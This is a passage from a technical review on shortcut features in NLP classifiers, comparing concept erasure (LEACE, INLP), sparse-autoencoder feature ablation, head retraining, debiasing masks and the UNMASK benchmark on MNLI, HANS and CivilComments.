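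The biography results suggest that the distinction matters. LEACE, which erased gender over the whole dataset, reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Over all the biographies, no linear probe could have predicted gender better than a constant guess, yet the refitted classifier still treated men and women in the same profession differently.

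### Non-linear probes

After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced a linear probe to chance on the GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also non-linear, did no better than chance, so whether gender appears erased depends on the probe. LEACE can also miss non-linear information. If two coordinates are individually random but their product indicates a negation, the means of the two groups are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing.

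Linear erasure can leave information that non-linear layers could still decode. This matters less when the edit is applied just before a linear classification head, because no non-linear layer follows it. It matters more when the edit comes earlier in the network, since the layers after it are non-linear. Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks tend to store features in linear form, but they concede that a network trained under such an edit might learn to encode the property in another way.

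Some researchers have tried non-linear erasure. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's fixed direction with the gradient of a neural probe, so a different direction is removed from each vector. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE, then learns a further projection to remove what remains. Neither has a guarantee as general as that of linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method could hide a property from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, because in the worst case the representation could hold the property in encrypted form.

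### Removing features found by sparse autoencoders

Concept erasure needs a labelled property. In SHIFT, the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a person instead chooses what to remove by inspecting the features that influence a classifier, then sets the task-irrelevant ones to zero. These features are directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of such directions, most with a coefficient of zero on any one input. A feature often responds to something a person can recognise. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a profession classifier with features that detect feminine pronouns.

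Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT improved the generalisation of a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Features that detect pronouns are easy to judge, however, because pronouns do not describe a person's job. A feature that detects "not" in an NLI hypothesis would be harder to judge, because it carries both the shortcut and part of the hypothesis's meaning.

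Later researchers turned SHIFT into a standard test of autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. They train a classifier on data where, for instance, profession and gender are correlated, set the gender features to zero, and measure accuracy on balanced data. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the score as the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

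The oracle is a probe trained directly on the desired concept. If removal raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and the oracle scored 95%, $S$ would be 0.57. Results depend on the autoencoder's training method. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a modified method scored higher than the standard one on Pythia 160M, a small language model, regardless of how many features the autoencoder could use at once.

Removing a feature can fail even when an autoencoder has learned the correct direction for it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the autoencoder can fail to activate that direction when the feature is present, in which case setting the activation to zero has no effect. The paper therefore compares how much an ablation changes its target with how much it changes everything else.

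The choice of features to remove can also depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders with different random initializations on the same image models and matched features that pointed in similar directions. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of matched features, depending on the setting. If language models behave similarly, a list of features that a person approved for removal in one autoencoder would not carry over reliably to another.

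## The case for keeping shortcut features and changing how they are used

Erasure and contrastive training both try to reduce the shortcut information in a representation. The argument for instead keeping shortcut features and changing how the classifier uses them depends on two premises. There is good evidence for the first, that a representation can encode a property the classification head doesn't use. The second, that some shortcut features carry meaning the task requires, is true of the input text but less clearly true of the final vector the head receives.

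### Encoded but unused

Suppose a shortcut shifts the representation by a vector $v$. If $u_j$ and $u_k$ are the head's weights for labels $j$ and $k$, the shift changes the difference between the two labels' scores by:

$$(u_j-u_k)\cdot v$$

If this product is zero for every pair of labels, the shortcut has no effect on the prediction, but a probe can still detect it along $v$.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether encoders keep a property that is useless for their task. They selected 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They trained one set of encoders on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs, then probed both sets for tense. For one encoder, the probe scored 82.8% when the encoder had been trained on the past-tense pairs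 and 82.9% when it had been trained on the ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for the number of the subject and object were similar.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the same encoder started from random vectors, the tense probe scored only about 63%, but again varying tense in the training data made almost no difference. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the label depended on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though smaller encoders retained less of this irrelevant information.

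These encoders were simpler than BERT, and training does not push a model to either use or discard a property that is constant. A real shortcut predicts the label, so training encourages the model to use it.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property to predict words. The researchers removed the property from BERT's final vectors with INLP, an iterative projection method, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

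| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases started and ended, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. In this test, however, BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word masked, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to between 56% and 57%, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

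Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence.

The rise in extractability that Mendelson and Belinkov found after debiasing therefore does not show that the models relied more on shortcuts. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested models' behaviour for this reason. But an encoded shortcut may still affect predictions, and testing this requires changing the shortcut and seeing whether the prediction changes.

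### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. A director's name may predict whether a film review is favourable, but replacing the name does not change the review's sentiment. In NLI, however, removing a negation can change the correct label. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but the contradiction disappears without "not".

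They describe the difference with two probabilities. Let $Y(X_i=x_i)$ be the label an example would have if feature $X_i$ took the value $x_i$. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature changes the label, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label:

$$\text{PN}=p\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \mid X_i=x_i,\,Y=y\big)$$

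$$\text{PS}=p\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \mid X_i\neq x_i,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

An irrelevant feature, such as the director's name, has low necessity and low sufficiency. Negation has high necessity but low sufficiency, because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often does not create a contradiction.

Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then relabelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a planted punctuation mark. If each estimate comes from 20 examples, the true value for negation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, but it is still clearly higher than the value for punctuation.

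A feature can be necessary for the task and still be a shortcut, as "did not" is in FEVER. Debiasing should remove the influence of annotators' habits while preserving that of the feature's meaning.

Removing a whole feature can reduce task accuracy. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI data balanced so that overlap did not predict the label, then used INLP to remove overlap from the model's vectors. After about 300 rounds, probe accuracy had fallen sharply, but so had task accuracy on the difficult overlapping pairs, even with a refitted classifier. Removing the planted punctuation barely affected task accuracy. When they removed negation, task accuracy fell later but suddenly. Because the training data were balanced, a correlation between the shortcut and the label cannot easily explain the damage. However, INLP deletes many more directions than LEACE, and the experiment lacks the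 random-direction control that Elazar and colleagues used.

An artificial task shows why a model might need to detect a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if either the first two numbers match or the number 2 appears somewhere, but not both. If 2 appears in half of the sequences, independently of whether the first two numbers match, its presence alone doesn't predict the label, but a model that can't detect it can do no better than chance. In this task, the presence of 2 remained easy to extract however strongly it correlated with the label. When the label depended only on the first two numbers, the presence of 2 became harder to extract as the correlation weakened.

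This may explain why debiased models still encode negation and overlap, because they have to combine these features with others. The MNLI results only partly fit this explanation. Balancing the training data reduced the compression score for planted punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2 but barely changed the score for overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. However, product of experts and debiased focal loss left the punctuation about as extractable as before, with scores of 42.9 and 48.5, so whether debiasing removes a feature does not depend only on whether the feature is irrelevant.

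The argument also has a gap, because a feature can be necessary in the text without being necessary in the vector that the head receives. In the number task, the encoder must detect the 2, but it could discard that information once it has computed the label, since a final vector that recorded only the correct label would be enough for perfect classification. The INLP experiment shows that RoBERTa mixes overlap with task information, but it doesn't show that every good encoder must. DCT, for example, made negation harder to extract on MNLI without lowering accuracy.

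### Whether every single-feature correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no feature should predict the label by itself in a language understanding task, so no single-word correlation is legitimate. With two labels, this means $p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. "Amazing" usually indicates a favourable review, but a competent reader considers the context, knowing that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. In their view, a model that relies on the correlation has learned how often people use the word in certain reviews, not how to understand those reviews.

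They model annotator bias as a process of rejection. Suppose an annotator thinks of examples in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels, but discards a fraction $r$ of the unfavourable ones. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the favourable share is:

$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1-r)/2}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r=0.5$, two thirds of them are favourable. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this share, but it makes the bias easier to detect.

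Gardner and colleagues tested whether each of about 28,000 words in SNLI deviated from the expected one third of occurrences per label. Even with a strict correction for the number of tests, they found many more deviations than earlier studies had, including common words such as "for" and "to". By their criterion, a word that occurs 100 times must have about 57% of its occurrences under one label to count as an artefact, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. A statistically clear artefact can therefore be a weak cue. These cues still influenced a model trained on SNLI. When the researchers gave it single words as input, which they acknowledge is unnatural, words strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than weakly associated ones.

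In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that a word can correlate with a label without affecting it. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a favourable review, but replacing it with another dish need not change the sentiment. He thinks researchers should remove this kind of correlation.

Eisenstein's other example combines a plain or negated verb with a positive or negative adjective, as in "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing". If 10% of both favourable and unfavourable sentences contain a negation, negation does not predict the label, but positive adjectives appear in 90% of favourable sentences and 10% of unfavourable ones. Both features become uninformative only if half of the sentences under each label contain a negation, which is unlikely in ordinary language. Even then, removing the negation from a sentence would reverse its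 meaning. He concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words does too little. Suppose the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Every word appears equally often under each label, but a model could memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing ever longer combinations would eventually leave nothing to learn. They also argue that some correlations are useful defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should be able to assume this unless the text indicates otherwise.

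These replies weaken the claim that every dataset should be free of single-word correlations, but even that claim doesn't imply that a model should be unable to detect the words. Gardner and colleagues hold that a sentence's meaning lies in how its features interact, and a model that cannot represent "not" cannot learn how it interacts with other features. Both sides therefore have reason to let the model represent negation, though they disagree about how far to balance the data.

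### Retraining only the head

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2023. It keeps the encoder and changes only how the head weights its features. Ravuru and Srivastava apply it to MNLI in four steps:

1. Train the whole classifier as usual.
2. Divide examples into groups by label and by whether the shortcut is present. With MNLI's three labels, one shortcut gives six groups.
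3. Sample the same number of examples from each group, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Freeze the encoder and retrain the head on the balanced sample $B$.

In the notation used earlier for the encoder $\mathcal{R}$ and a linear head, the last step is:

$$\min_{U,c}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(\text{softmax}(U\,\mathcal{R}(x)+c),\,y\big)$$

The balanced sample $B$ can be small. MNLI has only 261 fully overlapping pairs that are not entailments, so with two labels and four equal groups, $B$ would have at most 1,044 examples. That would be very little data for retraining BERT's 110 million parameters, but a three-label head has just 2,307 parameters.

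The original DFR method needs groups labelled by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava cite a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for it on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The 16 groups are defined by the toxicity label and eight demographic identities.

The correlated version of the two-coordinate example from the discussion of erasure shows what a balanced head can and cannot do. Both coordinates carry task information, but the shortcut shifts only the first. The table gives the accuracy of a linear head fitted by least squares.

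| Head | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut misleads | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 93% | 46% | 70% |
| Retrained on balanced data | 87% | 59% | 73% |
| Trained after erasing the first coordinate | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Retraining on balanced data gives the best average because the first coordinate also contains task information, which erasure discards. But the retrained head still does worse where the shortcut misleads, so erasure is better when performance on the worst group matters more than the average. Retraining also cannot add task information that the encoder never learned.

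### Switching weights off

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, keep all the weights of a trained model but switch some of them off. They give each weight $W_{ij}$ a score $S_{ij}$ and apply a mask:

$$W'_{ij}=\begin{cases}W_{ij} & \text{if } S_{ij}\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the scores and leaves the original weights frozen. In most of the experiments, it uses debiased focal loss with a bias-only model, which is either BERT trained on 2,000 examples or a tiny BERT. Finding a mask takes 12 passes through the data, so the method saves no training time. Its advantage is that users can switch between masks or return to the original model. Each mask needs one bit per weight, or about 14 megabytes for BERT.

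The table compares masks with retraining the whole model on MNLI. The last column covers entailed pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, where the negation cue points to the wrong label.

| Method | Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 84.38 | 61.97 | 78.47 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | – | 83.15 | 64.16 | 77.87 |
| Full retraining | BERT, 2,000 examples | 81.02 | 67.06 | 74.82 |
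| Mask | BERT, 2,000 examples | 81.85 | 68.69 | 75.58 |
| Full retraining | tiny BERT | 83.03 | 67.75 | 72.36 |
| Mask | tiny BERT | 82.24 | 67.86 | 73.95 |
| Mask, product of experts | hypothesis only | 82.87 | 64.26 | 79.03 |

The masks did about as well as full retraining on HANS, with a similar drop on MNLI. Masking without a debiasing loss produced about a third of the best mask's gain on HANS. The masks that helped most on HANS increased negation errors, while the mask from a hypothesis-only model slightly reduced them. On FEVER-Symmetric, the results were within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Meissner and colleagues ran five seeds but did not report the variation between them, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

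Masks support the case for keeping shortcut features less strongly than DFR does. They switch off weights throughout the network, especially in the early layers and the attention modules, so they can change what the representation encodes. The original features remain available only because the mask can be removed.

### Whether a kept shortcut can return

Advocates of removal reply that a head can start using a shortcut again if the representation still encodes it. In the two-coordinate example, retraining the balanced head on the original data would return accuracy to the 46% in the first row of the table on examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. If the first coordinate were removed, no new head could use it.

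In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov give some support to this concern. They debiased models during fine-tuning on two tasks, then measured the gender bias in the predictions and how easily a probe could extract gender from the representation. The probe's results were a better indicator of debiasing than an adapted version of WEAT, a standard test of associations between word vectors. They also revealed cases of "superficial debiasing", which suggests that a model's predictions can improve more than its representation does.

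This evidence applies best to shortcuts that are irrelevant to the task, such as planted punctuation. A person's gender does not determine their occupation, so a representation used to predict occupations can lose information about gender without losing anything the task requires. But a model may encode negation and overlap strongly because it has learned to interpret them correctly, so their high extractability is weak evidence that debiasing was superficial. To test the objection directly for NLI, researchers could retrain the heads of several debiased encoders on the same biased data and compare how far each model returns to the shortcut.

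How much the objection matters depends on how the model is used next. If the balanced head stays in place, the encoded shortcut gains no new influence. If someone fine-tunes the whole network on biased data, the encoder can relearn the shortcut from the text, even after it has been erased. The advantage of removal is clearest when many people train new heads on one frozen encoder.

Even then, removal may be incomplete. In the biography experiment with LEACE, a refitted classifier still treated men and women in the same profession differently. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

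## Does removing shortcut features make models more robust than the alternatives?

Existing experiments do not show that removing shortcut features works better than reweighting examples or retraining the head. The broadest comparison is UNMASK, a preprint by Ravuru and Srivastava that applies eight debiasing methods to the same classifiers. On MNLI, a version of product of experts raised HANS accuracy the most, while erasure with LEACE raised it less and lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. On a dataset of toxic comments, retraining the head worked best. However, the comparison leaves out DCT, InterpoLL and the decorrelation methods, which include some of the most promising ways of training a representation.

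### How UNMASK finds cues and tests for their use

UNMASK starts without a list of known shortcuts and works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o corrects it. Merging duplicates reduces 625 proposals to 172.
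3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the sample and again in the rest. The pipeline ranks these by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.
4. A screening test looks at examples where a cue points to the wrong label. The cue goes forward if the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the cue is absent.
5. GPT-4o edits the cue out of a sample of pairs while trying to preserve the correct label. The Python code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without knowing the intended answer.

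If $x_j$ is an original pair, $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ its edited version and $y_k$ the label that the cue predicts, the effect of removing the cue is:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[p_\theta(y_k\mid x_j^{\text{cf}})-p_\theta(y_k\mid x_j)\Big]$$

A classifier counts as using the cue if this average is below −3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. By this test, BERT uses nine of the ten MNLI cues and RoBERTa uses six. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

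| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Effect of removal on BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (three versions) | entailment | 3.1 to 3.5 | −11.4 to −15.0 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | both |
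| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolute terms in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | neither |

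The last cue has the strongest correlation with its label but failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to suggest that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue just because it correlates strongly with a label in the data. But they had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, and they calculate that this gave them a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The cue's average effect on BERT was also larger than the effects of two cues that passed, so the failure is weak evidence that BERT ignores it.

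The edits are imperfect. In one example, the premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis says that neither kind may, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". Such edits could make a classifier look less dependent on negation than it is.

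Other errors work in the opposite direction. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 NLI edits preserved the label on a strict reading, and all 50 on a lenient one. The five doubtful edits drifted towards neutral. If 10% of edits changed the label completely and BERT's predictions followed, that alone could lower the average probability by up to ten percentage points. GPT-4o also removes several cues at once when they occur together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

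### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where they expected to find no shortcuts. The pipeline selected ten patterns per dataset, mostly words such as "awful" and "excellent", which correlate with the label because they express the opinion the model has to classify. There were enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT did not meet the test's criterion for using any of them. Rewriting the reviews without these words, while keeping the opinion, changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. This control used a single training run per dataset.

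The researchers then debiased the IMDB model against these eight cues, even though BERT did not depend on them. Retraining the head barely changed accuracy (92.1% to 91.9%), but LEACE reduced it to 72.2% because the directions that predicted the cue words also encoded much of the sentiment. Erasure can therefore reduce accuracy even when a classifier has no shortcut to correct.

### The comparison on MNLI and HANS

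The debiasing methods received different information about the shortcuts. In product of experts, the bias-only model took as input which confirmed cues each example had. A variant added inverse-probability weights, which give more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. LEACE erased the confirmed cues. The head-retraining method, and a version of it that fine-tuned the whole model, used them to form balanced groups. SCER, which penalises reliance on a shortcut's direction, received only a standard indicator of negation. Just train twice (JTT) received no cues. It trains an ordinary model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

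The table shows HANS accuracy with the standard deviation over three runs. The two middle columns split BERT's score into non-entailed and entailed pairs. These two scores are calculated from the overall score and the reported scores for the three kinds of non-entailed pair.

| Method | BERT, overall | BERT, non-entailed | BERT, entailed | RoBERTa, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.41 ± 1.65 | 5.4 | 99.4 | 74.48 ± 1.44 |
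| Product of experts with inverse weights | 64.99 ± 4.44 | 36.5 | 93.5 | 78.56 ± 0.63 |
| Product of experts | 63.84 ± 4.08 | 32.9 | 94.8 | 78.01 ± 1.14 |
| SCER | 59.59 ± 2.87 | 21.3 | 97.9 | 75.29 ± 1.17 |
| JTT | 58.22 ± 2.06 | 31.2 | 85.2 | 72.45 ± 0.32 |
| LEACE | 57.34 ± 4.19 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 71.57 ± 5.44 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 56.84 ± 3.54 | 16.3 | 97.3 | 76.73 ± 0.73 |

The weighted product of experts raised BERT's score by 12.58 points, about 4.6 standard errors, and lost no more than 1.2 points on MNLI. SCER scored between product of experts and LEACE, but with three runs each, both differences could be due to chance.

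LEACE outperformed every other method on the pairs that break the overlap rule, but it misclassified about a quarter of the entailed pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava report its accuracy on entailed pairs as 72.17%, a little below the 74.6% that their other scores imply. They also state that every other method stayed above 97% on these pairs, but their figures imply lower accuracy for both versions of product of experts and only about 85% for JTT. Erasure is therefore not the only method that makes BERT answer "entailment" less often.

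The large drop in accuracy from LEACE may also be specific to BERT. On SNLI, which none of these models were trained on, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 62.6% but RoBERTa's only from 84.3% to 82.3%. Ravuru and Srivastava do not say whether they refitted the head after erasure. If they kept the original head, refitting it might recover some of BERT's lost accuracy.

The HANS gains are hard to attribute to work on particular shortcuts, partly because the ordinary BERT model scored about nine points lower on HANS than in most earlier studies, which left more room for improvement. The training schedule may be one reason for the low score. The listed settings imply about 1,900 updates but a warm-up of 2,000, so the learning rate may still have been rising when training ended.

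Methods that used no information about overlap also did well on HANS, which tests reliance on overlap. SCER used information only about negation and gained seven points. In one run, product of experts received only single words associated with each label and reached 60.5%, about eight points above the average for ordinary training. Most of the gain from product of experts therefore did not require information about the shortcut that HANS targets.

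Lower reliance on the cues did not guarantee a better HANS score either. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the editing test on some of the debiased BERT models. Retraining only the head reduced the effect of removing the cues by 62 ± 6%, compared with 52 ± 23% for product of experts, but it did not improve the HANS score. A head that gives less weight to overlap still needs some other way to classify "The judge called the lawyer" as not entailing "The lawyer called the judge".

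### Why the ranking reverses on CivilComments

In CivilComments, the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) explains that words for groups such as Muslims or black people are disproportionately associated with toxic comments. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups defined by identity and label.

| Method | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
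|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.97 ± 1.32 | 55.66 ± 0.67 |
| Head retraining | 71.84 ± 1.94 | 72.12 ± 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 67.03 ± 2.73 | 71.78 ± 1.71 |
| SCER | 67.06 ± 0.49 | 67.57 ± 0.89 |
| Product of experts | 65.96 ± 0.99 | 64.88 ± 1.58 |
| LEACE | 65.41 ± 0.93 | 64.55 ± 0.89 |
| Product of experts with inverse weights | 64.66 ± 1.03 | 61.81 ± 0.34 |

Head retraining failed on HANS but is now the best method on BERT, though it lowers average accuracy by 1.6 points. The weighted product of experts falls from first place to last among the debiasing methods. LEACE improves the worst group by six to nine points and does about as well as ordinary product of experts.

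Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the structure of the shortcuts. In NLI, the cues are patterns of wording and syntax spread across three labels, and they think a new linear head is too simple to correct for all of them. In CivilComments, the identity cues all point to the toxic label, and the encoder already separates toxic from non-toxic comments well, so the new head only has to change the weight on identity cues.

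Some of their results fit this account. Training the whole BERT model on balanced groups, instead of only the head, helped on HANS but lowered the worst-group score on CivilComments by about five points. However, the head's simplicity does not explain all of the results. When the researchers divided MNLI into six groups by label and negation, retraining BERT's head lowered accuracy on the worst group from 62.1% to 37.9%. The original head was also linear, so the retrained one could have matched its accuracy.

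Unstable fitting is probably part of the explanation. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original head-retraining recipe, which uses a different form of regularisation, BERT's MNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. The main comparison uses a more stable recipe, but BERT still lost 3.4 points on MNLI.

The ranking on CivilComments also depends on which cues are used. When the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity replaced UNMASK's cues, product of experts reached 69.3 ± 1.1% in the worst group, while head retraining fell to 64.8 ± 6.9%. Head retraining's results varied too much between runs to show which method is better with these words, but its large lead with UNMASK's cues depends on having good groups.

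With UNMASK's cues, product of experts mainly moved errors between groups. Its accuracy averaged 77.64% over the 16 groups, compared with 77.67% for ordinary training. It was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups than product of experts with simpler cues, but less accurate on all eight toxic groups. A better worst-group score can therefore reflect a different balance between false alarms and missed toxicity.

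Some of the CivilComments cues are also probably not shortcuts. BERT used all ten, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, 66.8 points. An insult is evidence of toxicity, much as "awful" is evidence of a bad review.

Example-level methods can still work well on CivilComments. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* applied a further correction to models trained with JTT and raised worst-group accuracy by 14.8 points on CivilComments and 3.4 on MNLI. It divided CivilComments into only four groups, so its scores are not comparable with UNMASK's.

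### Whether less encoding causes more robustness

Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased models usually encode the targeted shortcuts more strongly, but speculated that removing this information would help models generalise. DCT's results appear to support this idea, since the method made shortcuts harder to extract and also raised HANS accuracy. Lyu and colleagues concluded that DCT works by reducing shortcut features, whereas example-level methods only change how the model responds to them.

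Together, the two studies show that a model can become more robust whether its shortcuts become easier or harder to extract, so robustness doesn't require removing them. This is possible because a shortcut's influence depends both on how far it shifts the representation and on how much weight the head gives to the direction of that shift.

Suppose debiasing makes the shift a third larger but halves the component of the head's weights along it. The shortcut's influence then falls by a third, even though a probe may find the shortcut more easily. Halving the shift without changing the head's weights would halve the influence.

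Correlations across methods cannot separate these routes. In Mendelson and Belinkov's eight debiased MNLI models, the correlation between the compression score for overlap and the gain on HANS was 0.36. In the four debiased MNLI models that Lyu and colleagues tested, the correlation between compression and HANS accuracy was −0.94. Confidence regularisation had the highest compression and the lowest HANS score of those four, while DCT had the lowest compression and the highest score. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the two studies scored different parts of HANS, but the change of sign shows how much the result depends on which methods a study includes.

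Mendelson and Belinkov's experiment with different strengths of debiased focal loss comes closer to a causal test. However, changing the strength changes the weights of the training examples, so the experiment does not show how extractability affects robustness when those weights stay fixed.

DCT makes shortcut features harder to extract, but its extra copies of training examples and its contrastive loss could each improve HANS accuracy in other ways. LEACE tests removal more directly because, without retraining the encoder, it removes the information that linear probes can detect. Its small overall gain in UNMASK suggests that removal alone is not enough.

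Removing examples from the dataset does not isolate the effect of what the model encodes either, because it changes both the training data and the correlation between shortcuts and labels. Korakakis and colleagues deleted every MNLI training example that had high overlap and an entailment label, or a negated hypothesis and a contradiction label. They describe the result as a setting without the known easy shortcuts. But any high-overlap pairs that remain are never entailments, so high overlap now predicts non-entailment. Ordinary training on the reduced data scored only 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS. InterpoLL reached 65.3% and 71.9%, so its advantage does not depend on the usual direction of these two shortcuts.

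### An experiment that varies removal alone

A decisive experiment would vary the amount of shortcut information in the representation while keeping the training examples and their weights the same. The closest existing design freezes the encoder, erases the shortcut and trains a new linear head. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) used this design to compare erasure methods on MNLI and two image datasets.

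To reduce the damage to task information, their own method trains a shortcut probe and a task probe together and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular:

$$\min_{w_{\text{sp}},\,w_{\text{mt}},\,b_{\text{sp}},\,b_{\text{mt}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(w_{\text{sp}}\cdot z_i+b_{\text{sp}},\,y_{\text{sp},i}\big)+\ell\big(w_{\text{mt}}\cdot z_i+b_{\text{mt}},\,y_{\text{mt},i}\big)\Big]\quad\text{with } w_{\text{sp}}\cdot w_{\text{mt}}=0$$

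Here $z_i$ is the representation, and the subscripts mark the shortcut ("spurious") and the main task. The method repeats this search to separate further shortcut and task directions, then deletes only the shortcut ones. Holstege and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier erasure methods on all three datasets. It relies on shortcut and task information lying in perpendicular directions, which may not hold for overlap and entailment.

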